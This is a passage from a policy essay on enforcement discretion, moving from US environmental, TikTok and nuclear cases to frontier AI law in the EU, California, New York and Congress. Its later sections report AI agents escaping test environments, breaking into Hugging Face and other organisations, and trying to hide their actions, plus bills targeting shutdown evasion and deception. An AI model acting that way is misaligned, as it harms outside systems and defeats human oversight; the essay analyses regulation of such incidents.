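Courts may be unable to enforce even a clear command to officials if nobody has standing, which is the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states challenged federal guidelines that prioritised arresting immigrants who were dangerous or had recently crossed the border, citing statutes under which the government "shall" arrest certain others too. The Supreme Court ruled against the states by eight votes to one. Five justices held that the states had no legally recognised interest in whether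 the government arrested or prosecuted someone else, although the states said they would have to spend more on prisons and services.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion listed situations in which the answer might differ. Congress might authorise a particular kind of plaintiff to sue, or an administration might wholly abandon its duty to make arrests or bring prosecutions. A policy might give people legal benefits as well as sparing them enforcement. The prisoners in *Cook* had a personal stake because the states intended to inject them with the drug. A person who drinks slightly contaminated water would find it harder to show an injury, especially if thousands of others drink it too.

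### Whether officials should announce such policies

Price (2014), in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty*, argues that American officials may decline to enforce a law in a particular case, for reasons specific to that case, but need authority from Congress to suspend it for a whole category of offenders or to license violations in advance. English kings claimed the power to suspend statutes and to excuse chosen people from them until Parliament rejected both claims in 1689. Price thinks the American Constitution also denies the president these powers by requiring him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". If presidents could stop enforcing any law they disliked, they would have a kind of second veto that Congress could not override.

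Price accepts that officials with too many cases have to choose among them. He asks them to set priorities without substituting their own policy for the legislature's, and admits that the difference is often a matter of attitude. Two agencies with identical records might both ignore small discharges, one because it is busy with large ones and the other because its head thinks the ban is foolish. Price would object only to the second.

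Congress can also authorise exceptions. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from a hazardous pollutant standard for up to two years if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. A president who uses that power for another purpose may be breaking the law, but a court at least has those two conditions to apply.

*The Case for Categorical Nonenforcement* (Osofsky 2015) defends some announced policies of nonenforcement. It focuses on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has far more tax law than it has the budget to enforce. The IRS can announce that it will not enforce a provision, set priorities, or leave the choice to individual agents, but under each method some taxpayers escape enforcement. An announcement lets voters and Congress see and debate the decision, and it makes staff more likely to treat similar people alike.

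The alternative to an announced policy is often a secret one. Murray, in *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement*, cites a 1930 survey in which at least 90% of roughly 300 local prosecutors admitted never enforcing some laws. Murray argues that prosecutors have always exempted whole categories of offence, and that critics object mainly when reformers do it openly. Price could reply that ignoring statutes is not lawful just because prosecutors have long done it. Secrecy also preserves some deterrence, since a manager who is only fairly sure that nobody will prosecute may still run the filter.

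Current law nonetheless gives agencies a reason to keep nonenforcement quiet. Velikonja (2018), in *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, points out that courts may strike down an announced policy covering a whole category but will not review a large, unannounced reduction in enforcement. Under President Ronald Reagan, enforcement fell by at least 70% at the EPA and two other agencies, partly because his administration sought to cut their budgets. Secrecy also helps some beneficiaries more than others, because an agency can privately tell a dozen large companies that it has lost interest in enforcing a rule but can't do that with several million immigrants. Velikonja wants agencies to publicly explain large changes in enforcement so that journalists and Congress can compare the reasons with the record, but she does not want judges to review every decline.

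#### Planning on a promise

A promise not to enforce usually does not bind the government if it changes its mind, as Price (2020) explains in *The Enforcement Mess*. This weakens another argument for announcements, that they help firms plan. Courts have sometimes protected defendants when officials had told them their conduct was lawful, but not when officials had only promised to leave them alone. If the plating works switches off its filter and a new agency head cancels the policy a year later, the works could face a maximum fine of about $9.1 million for that year's discharges, so a careful manager might leave the filter running.

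Price thinks this is harsh but mostly necessary, since otherwise officials could change the law by encouraging people to rely on their promises. In 2020, though, the Supreme Court stopped the Trump administration from ending a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation, because the administration had not properly considered how far those immigrants had come to depend on it. Price expects the decision to have little effect on other cases. If he is wrong, officials who dislike a statute have more reason to announce that they will not enforce it, because their successors will find the policy hard to repeal.

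Osofsky's argument is strongest where full enforcement is impossible, as it is for tax. It is weaker for an absolute ban that covers only a few easily identified firms. An agency with the staff to deal with all 12 plating works doesn't have to ignore any of them. If it announced that it would not enforce the ban, it would be choosing not to apply the law, rather than being open about a choice it couldn't avoid.

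### Four policies

#### Pollution monitoring during the pandemic

The Clean Water Act requires the EPA to make plants monitor their discharges and report the results. On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing and reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. Firms had to keep records of what they had missed and why, and return to compliance as soon as possible. The policy applied from 13 March to 31 August. It did not cover crimes, and the EPA still expected plants to obey their pollution limits.

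There was good reason for this, since laboratories had closed and sending a technician to take a sample might have spread the disease. But a plant that stops measuring can also pollute more without anyone knowing, and its own reports will not show whether it did.

Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson avoided this problem in a 2021 study by using government air monitors. They compared counties with many industrial sites reporting toxic releases to counties with few, before and after the announcement. Fine-particle pollution rose in the more industrial counties relative to the others. This suggests that some plants took advantage of the policy, but it can't prove it, because the pandemic was also changing what factories produced and how much people drove.

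Environmental groups asked the EPA to make firms tell the public when they stopped monitoring, and sued when the agency did not respond. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in July 2020 because the groups lacked standing.

#### Accidental killing of birds

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 makes it a crime to kill a protected bird without permission "at any time, by any means or in any manner". Read literally, it covers a driver whose car hits a sparrow. For decades the Fish and Wildlife Service did not pursue drivers and concentrated on companies that ignored warnings about known dangers, such as uncovered pits of oil waste. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP pleaded guilty under the Act and agreed to pay $100 million for the deaths of birds.

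Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the Act covered accidental deaths at all, and from 2017 so did successive administrations:

| Date | Decision | Are accidental deaths a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Interior Department opinion under Obama | Yes |
| December 2017 | Interior Department opinion under Trump | No |
| August 2020 | Federal court in New York rejects the Trump opinion | Yes |
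| January 2021 | Regulation in Trump's last weeks | No |
| October 2021 | Biden administration revokes the regulation | Yes |
| April 2025 | Interior Department restores the December 2017 opinion | No |

These were interpretations of the statute, which Price distinguishes from enforcement policies because they concern what the law forbids. An interpretation goes further than an enforcement policy, though in practice an oil company may not care which it gets. Under the old approach, ignoring a known hazard was still a crime, and the Service could use that to demand a net over a waste pit, whereas under the Trump interpretation the Service could only ask for one. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that Virginia had dropped plans for an artificial island to replace a seabird nesting ground that a tunnel project would destroy, after federal officials told the state that such measures were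 now voluntary.

The old approach also had a weakness, because it left every driver and window owner dependent on officials' good sense. Congress could have fixed this by banning accidental killing only where someone failed to take reasonable precautions, which is roughly the rule the Service was already enforcing.

#### TikTok

In 2024 Congress passed a law that made it illegal for companies to "distribute, maintain, or update" TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days, only if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that the parties had signed binding agreements.

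President Donald Trump made no such certification. On 20 January he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended the order several times during the year. App stores and hosting firms had reason to want more assurance than an order, because they faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user. A company with 100 million users could owe $500 billion. Apple and Google, which had removed TikTok from their app stores, restored it in February after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them.

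The letters, which the government released in July 2025, did more than promise not to prosecute. Bondi told Apple, Google and other companies that they had not violated the law and could keep providing services to TikTok. She also wrote that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period. She based this partly on the president's constitutional powers over national security and foreign affairs. The letters seem designed to overcome the usual rule that a later administration can pursue violations an earlier one ignored, but no court has decided whether they do.

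A shortage of staff can't explain this policy, because only a few well-known companies were involved and they distributed the app openly. Under the Act, the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall" pursue enforcement if she finds one. That wording is closer to the union election law than to the law in *Heckler*, so a court might well review a refusal to enforce. But only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and a plaintiff challenging a refusal would first have to show a personal injury from other people's access to TikTok.

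In September 2025 Trump declared that a planned sale of TikTok's American business, mostly to non-Chinese investors, would satisfy the law, and the deal closed in January 2026. Congress had considered how much delay to allow and set conditions that the president did not meet, though his supporters can say that the delay achieved what Congress wanted without shutting down an app that many Americans used.

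#### Nuclear reactors

US law forbids anyone to operate a nuclear reactor except "under and in accordance with a license". The licence includes detailed safety conditions. If an important pump breaks, for example, the operator may have 72 hours to repair it before having to shut the reactor down. If the repair will take 80 hours, insisting on the deadline might make the plant slightly less safe, because shutting down a reactor stresses its equipment and can cause problems.

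The operator can then ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a notice of enforcement discretion, explaining what went wrong, how long it needs, what it will do in the meantime and why the extra hours will not increase the risk to the public. NRC staff may decide by telephone if time is short, but the operator must follow up in writing. If the staff agree, they put their reasons in a letter that the NRC normally publishes. Running past the deadline remains a violation, and the NRC can still punish the operator for whatever caused the problem, such as poor maintenance of the pump.

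This is the most defensible of the four policies. It covers one reactor for a short time, and the operator must justify it. Outsiders can read the decision afterwards and count each plant's requests. The policy largely meets Nielson's tests for non-enforcement, which include a formal request and neutral standards, although the public cannot comment before a decision about an emergency at a particular plant.

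Unlike most agencies applying an absolute prohibition, the NRC wrote the 72-hour limit itself and could amend the licence, so waiving the limit does not overrule Congress. Its staff can also base the decision on whether running for eight more hours is riskier than shutting down. An FDA official asked to waive the Delaney Clause could not have relied on such a comparison, because Congress had already made the size of the risk irrelevant.

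### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has declined to enforce laws both openly and quietly. On 9 May 2025 the president directed the Energy Department "not to enforce" water conservation standards for showerheads, toilets and other fixtures. *The Washington Post*, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Trump Not Enforcing the Law*, reported that the law prohibits the department from weakening existing efficiency standards. The order therefore gave manufacturers relief that the department could not lawfully have granted by regulation.

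Enforcement of pipeline safety rules fell with less publicity. According to the *Post*'s figures, the responsible agency opened five cases in the first months of Trump's second term, compared with 91 in the same months under President Joe Biden, 68 in Trump's first term and 52 under President Barack Obama. It was unclear whether staff dismissals had contributed. Opponents could have called an announced policy of ignoring 95% of violations an abdication, but a 95% fall in cases with no announcement gives them much less to challenge, as Velikonja had warned.

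In a March 2025 memorandum, the EPA told staff that enforcement should not shut down any stage of energy production unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to health or a law expressly required it. In another that December, it told them to put "compliance first" and to prefer quick, cooperative solutions to formal action. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group founded by former EPA enforcement lawyers, reported in early 2026 that the government had filed far fewer civil pollution cases in the first year of Trump's second term than in Biden's first year. A count of lawsuits can't show whether plants polluted more. If the new approach works, independent pollution readings should stay level or improve while the number of cases falls.

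#### Technical violations on the railways

In April 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Prosecutorial Discretion of Enforcement Attorneys* (2026) added a sentence to the agency's enforcement policy stating that its lawyers may drop a case, for example over a "technical violation" that poses no "practical safety issue". The railways' trade association had asked for the change. The agency said it was putting existing practice in writing.

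The agency gives a persuasive example. Leaving an unattended railway car where it obstructs the next track is often very dangerous. But if that track has been out of service for years and the switch leading to it is locked and spiked, no train can arrive, and a fine would achieve little.

Two rail unions objected. SMART-TD, the larger one, feared that big railways would get violations dismissed by claiming that safety was not at stake. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen expected the wording to cause confusion and uneven enforcement. Both asked for definitions, but the Federal Railroad Administration refused to define either "technical violation" or "practical safety issue" because it wanted to stay flexible. SMART-TD also wanted a public report on every dismissal and a chance for workers to review the types of violation that the agency might dismiss. The agency said that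 it lacked the resources to report each dismissal separately, although its annual enforcement report will include them. Bloomberg Government's *Rail Regulator Sides With Industry on Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026) quotes a complaint that the agency "has a bad habit of protecting corporations".

Because the agency's lawyers still decide case by case, Price would probably not object much to the rule. But the rule has few of the advantages that Osofsky sees in an announcement, because a railway can't tell in advance which violations count as technical and a union can't check whether the lawyers treat railways alike. The large railways negotiate many cases at once in conferences with the agency's lawyers and technical experts. Publishing a short description of each dismissed violation would let outsiders see whether most resembled the locked-track example, and would probably take less time than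 the negotiation.

### Citizen suits

Congress can rely less on officials by letting private people enforce a prohibition. Under the Clean Water Act, an anglers' association whose members fish downstream of the plating works can sue the works after giving 60 days' notice to the works, the state and the EPA. If the association wins, the court can order the works to stop and to pay a fine to the Treasury. The works may also have to pay the anglers' legal fees. The anglers can still sue if the EPA announces that it will not enforce the rule, and they can infer from the announcement that nobody else is likely to sue.

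Officials can protect a firm from a citizen suit by suing it first, because the Clean Water Act blocks such a suit if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation. When Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, a company discharging too much mercury into a South Carolina river, Laidlaw asked the state to sue. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the environmental group could go to court. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution, let the group's case proceed and eventually fined Laidlaw $405,800.

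The Supreme Court upheld the group's right to sue in 2000. Its members had stopped swimming and fishing in the river because they were reasonably concerned about the pollution, and they did not have to prove that the mercury had harmed the river. But the Court had held in 1987 that citizens can't sue over violations that are entirely in the past. A firm that causes one disastrous spill and then complies is therefore safe from citizen suits, although the government can still fine it.

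Citizens can also sue the EPA if it fails to perform a duty that leaves it no discretion. These suits have worked well for missed deadlines but poorly for enforcement. The Clean Water Act provides that when the EPA finds certain violations, it "shall" issue an order or bring a civil action. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the agency could choose to do neither, citing the presumption in *Heckler*. The word "shall" is therefore not enough on its own to make enforcement mandatory. The judges in the thiopental case read it as a command because the provisions around it supported that reading.

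Many statutes do not allow citizen suits at all:

| Prohibition | Who can sue a violator if the federal government will not |
|---|---|
| Polluting a river in breach of a permit | Affected citizens, after 60 days' notice |
| Killing migratory birds | Nobody |
| Distributing TikTok before a sale | Nobody |
| Operating a reactor in breach of its licence | Nobody, though anyone can petition the NRC to act |

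Adding citizen suits to every absolute prohibition would have a drawback, because private groups don't have to share officials' sense of proportion. A group could sue over a harmless trace of a banned substance while the agency was busy with a plant that was killing fish. Groups that choose cases for the legal fees may prefer violations that are easy to prove over those that do the most damage. A court can set a low fine for a trivial violation, but the firm will still have to pay its lawyers.

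Citizen suits also depend on the discharge reports that plants must file under the Clean Water Act. Groups that sue under the Act rely heavily on these reports, which can prove a violation without anyone entering the site. When an agency excuses firms from monitoring, as the EPA did in 2020, it removes much of this evidence. Citizens can still sue over the missing reports, but they may never learn what the plants discharged.

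## Which rules for frontier AI developers are absolute, and how they have been enforced so far

Few laws that apply to frontier AI developers are absolute bans. The European Union prohibits some uses of AI outright, but its rules on building and releasing powerful models mostly require developers to manage risk adequately and tell officials what they are doing. California and New York mainly require disclosure. The strictest proposal, a complete ban on superintelligent AI, is still a bill in the US Congress.

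| Law or bill | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Prohibitions, some of them absolute | Applied since February 2025, with an addition in December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Disclosure, reporting and qualified duties | Applied since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure and reporting | In force since January 2026 |
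| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure and reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Absolute prohibition | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty to be able to shut systems down, and reporting | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and reporting | Bill |

### Europe's prohibitions

Article 5 of the AI Act lists uses of AI that are banned for everyone. The clearest example is building a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A company can't defend itself by showing that the database is useful or that asking people's permission would cost too much.

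Other parts of Article 5 have conditions or exceptions. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Part of the ban on social scoring is not absolute because it depends on whether a person's treatment was "unjustified or disproportionate". Police may use live facial recognition in public for a few listed purposes, such as searching for an abducted child.

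Most of these bans concern what someone does with an AI system, so they affect frontier developers only occasionally. A newer ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, could affect them more. It forbids selling or using in the EU any AI system that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

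The obvious targets are "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. But a general image model may also produce such pictures if a user gets around its safeguards, and officials will have to decide when that makes the model itself illegal. The Commission, the EU's executive, has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The ban took effect before the guidelines were final.

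On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had taken "effective mitigating measures" against nudification apps. It had used the same Act in January 2026 to open an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This is a sensible way to reach many small app makers through a few large platforms. But it meant asking whether the platforms' precautions were good enough, a test the ban does not apply to the apps.

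National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban. Enforcement could therefore be stricter in some countries than in others, much as some teams of Dutch food inspectors were stricter than others. People can also go to court themselves, so a lenient authority can't fully protect a company as it could under the many American statutes that only the government can enforce.

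### The duties on general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The EU's AI Act requires everyone who provides one in the EU to document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and ensure what the Commission calls "adequate cybersecurity".

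The duties to document, publish, notify and report are strict in that a company cannot skip them to save money, but they do not stop it from building or selling anything. The word "adequate" qualifies the cybersecurity duty. The duty to mitigate risk has no such qualifier, but it also has no stated limit on how much risk may remain. Officials therefore have to set that limit, as the EPA did when Congress asked it for an "ample margin of safety".

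A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter contains the nearest thing in Europe to a ban on dangerous models. Companies that sign the chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so a company with a high tolerance for risk can release a model that a more cautious competitor would have to hold back.

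The code's wording is flexible in smaller matters too. Its commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk calls for "appropriate" resources and a "balanced" approach. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published under the European Commission's name, interprets this commitment partly through two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. Under proportionality, a rule should not burden people more than its purpose requires, so a company can cite it to argue for doing less. The AI Office can resist that argument by citing *effet utile*, under which officials should read a rule so that it has some practical effect.

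The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. According to Mondaq, the breach has to be intentional or negligent. A careful company that breaks a rule by accident therefore has a defence against a fine, whereas civil liability under the US Clean Water Act is strict.

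### A year of dialogue, then questions

Model providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later. European legislators wrote this delay into the Act, so it was not an exercise of discretion by officials. Officials did decide how to use the year, and the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies about how they assessed and reduced risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, recalls the approach as very cooperative.

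The Commission promised particular help to companies that signed the code, according to a text reposted by EUbusiness. In July 2025 it had also said that if a signatory did not keep every commitment immediately, it would still treat the company as acting in good faith. It told companies that did not sign to expect more requests for information. The Commission was thus announcing leniency towards one class of companies, though it gave up little by doing so because nobody could be fined at the time. Most of the leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

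When the powers arrived, the AI Office played down the change. It still regarded dialogue as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and planned if anything to do more of it. Where dialogue is not enough, the Office can

- request information,
- demand access to a model in order to test it,
- require a company to reduce a risk,
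- impose a fine, or
- restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

This looks much like an enforcement pyramid. The European Commission's *Article 91* explains that the Office may open a "structured dialogue" even before it takes the first formal step of requesting information.

The Office also has few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. The report recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has far fewer frontier developers to supervise than the hundreds of thousands of sites a regulator of American factories must choose among, but evaluating a single model takes scarce expertise.

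#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on the 26th. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wrote about the requests that weekend.

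Accounts also differ on which companies received which questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies, without naming them. Mondaq reports that the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on sale, and asked a second group of more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

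If Mondaq is right, the Office chose the larger group partly because those companies had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. This is a reasonable way to choose targets, because a missing summary is easy to verify and the Office has few other options when a company avoids talking to it. It also rewards companies for talking, even if talking has not made their models safer.

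Companies could not safely ignore the requests, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request or giving a misleading answer can by itself lead to a fine. The Office can therefore punish a company for hiding a problem even if it never proves that the problem broke the law.

### The agents that left their test environments

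By then the Office had a more urgent case. In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents, built on two OpenAI models, took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI said it had been testing whether its models could carry out advanced hacking.

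Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during similar tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a setup mistake in tests at Irregular, a partner company, had given Claude access to the real internet instead of a simulation. Claude got in by fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

The Commission moved one step at a time:

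| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the incidents |
| 1 September | The Commission says it is "in close contact" with both companies |
| 14 October | Euronews names both as recipients of information requests |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies further questions |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that it plans formal proceedings |

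Both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In November the Commission had more basic questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. American river regulators also depend on what plants report, but a plant can at least test its own wastewater, while a developer may not notice an escape and so may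 leave it out of an honest report.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected the Commission to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So about five months after the first disclosure, the Commission had not fined or formally accused either company of anything.

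That is not especially slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission sent X a request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At a similar pace, a fine here would come in late 2028. Models change so quickly that the decision would probably concern ones nobody used any more, though it could still establish what the law requires.

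#### Whether the Act covers an escape

The Commission may also find that no rule was broken, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests.

The opposing argument starts from the duty on providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Mentioning development would achieve little if nothing a company did before selling a model could count. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, which does not describe an escape well. If either of the two OpenAI models was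 already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be harder to invoke for that model.

Another difficulty is that the duties already applied in July, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission can't fine them for what happened before then. The Commission could respond by focusing on what they did afterwards, such as how they changed their risk assessments, which it has asked about.

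It would also have to show intent or negligence. Mistakenly giving a hacking model access to the real internet during a test looks like negligence by somebody, but Anthropic could say its partner made the mistake. A court would then have to decide how closely a developer must supervise the people who test its models.

#### The American response

Virkkunen said several American states were also investigating. A criminal case against a developer would be difficult under the main federal hacking law, which punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor would need evidence that somebody at the company intended the unauthorised access, and the companies' accounts suggest that nobody did.

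Some members of Congress would rather rely on civil lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. If either bill passed, Hugging Face could sue whether or not officials pursued the case.

### California and New York

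California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

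SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it does not forbid any model. The law has no clause excusing a company that finds its own promises too expensive to keep. However, the company chooses those promises and can change them if it publishes its reasons.

Much then depends on interpretation, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking, without the safeguards its framework required for such models. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. This resembles the FDA's argument about what "induce cancer" meant, except that OpenAI had written the words it was interpreting.

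It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Loss of control of a model counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, which the break-in did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The agents tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, so California could argue that the deception was separate and had to be reported, while OpenAI could answer that concealment is part of hacking.

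In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Associated Press article *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Outside reviewers would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, as long as the company does not choose and pay them, the way polluters in Gujarat once chose and paid theirs.

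New York came closer to a prohibition when its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Their changes reportedly removed the ban before it could take effect.

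Even the original ban was not absolute, because a developer could have argued that a small risk was not "unreasonable" if the model was useful enough. But it would have given officials grounds to keep a model off the market. If the law only requires disclosure, a developer that honestly describes a serious risk and releases the model anyway may not have broken any rule.

### The bills in Congress

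#### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The sponsors' summaries include no defense based on cost, care or public benefit, so the prohibition would be absolute.

The bill's reach depends on its definition of superintelligence, which changed between the summary of 3 September and the bill's introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The release issued when they introduced the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes a system that "exceeds" human abilities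 "across most domains" and does not mention modification.

Suppose officials compare a system with skilled people in 100 kinds of work, and it does better in 45, equally well in 45 and worse in 10. It would be illegal under the September summary because it matches or exceeds people in 90, but the later wording would allow it because it exceeds them in fewer than half. A developer near that line could argue for months about which kinds of work to count.

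The second test in both versions covers a system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Officials would have to infer this capability from lesser abilities, such as hacking or deceiving the people who supervise the system, because nobody can check it by letting a system try. The absolute ban would therefore apply only after a very uncertain finding. The finding that triggered the Delaney Clause, that a chemical caused cancer in animals, was much easier to make.

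Crowell & Moring's lawyers describe the definition differently, listing the abilities to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut the AI down. These resemble the "dangerous capabilities" that the sponsors want a new federal department to find and remove. The difference matters because laboratories can test for each ability, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already entered a secured system without permission. If the ability to do that were enough by itself, the ban might cover existing models.

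The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy the most advanced systems. The pause might affect companies sooner than the ban, because it would apply whether or not anyone had built a superintelligence. It would also give them a strong interest in how quickly the department was set up.

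People who broke or evaded these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. A judge who thinks 20 years is excessive can impose a shorter sentence, but it is harder to see how a court could impose a lesser version of the penalty for companies.

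#### Shutdown powers

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but it would not ban any model. Developers would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a company to slow or stop a system. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

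According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million. A company that had earned $500 million from its system would owe that much after 25 days of defiance. But the department would be allowed, not required, to order a shutdown. If it declined to act, a court might refuse to review its decision, as happened with the FDA in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

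The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not cover such a case. A reportable incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses). The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a structured test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

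The exclusion has a good reason behind it, since testers routinely provoke bad behaviour and a company that had to report every instance might test less. But this reason applies only while the behaviour stays inside the test. Congress could keep the exclusion for contained tests and end it when a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. The EU's research exemption and California's definition of an incident could include a similar limit.

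#### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

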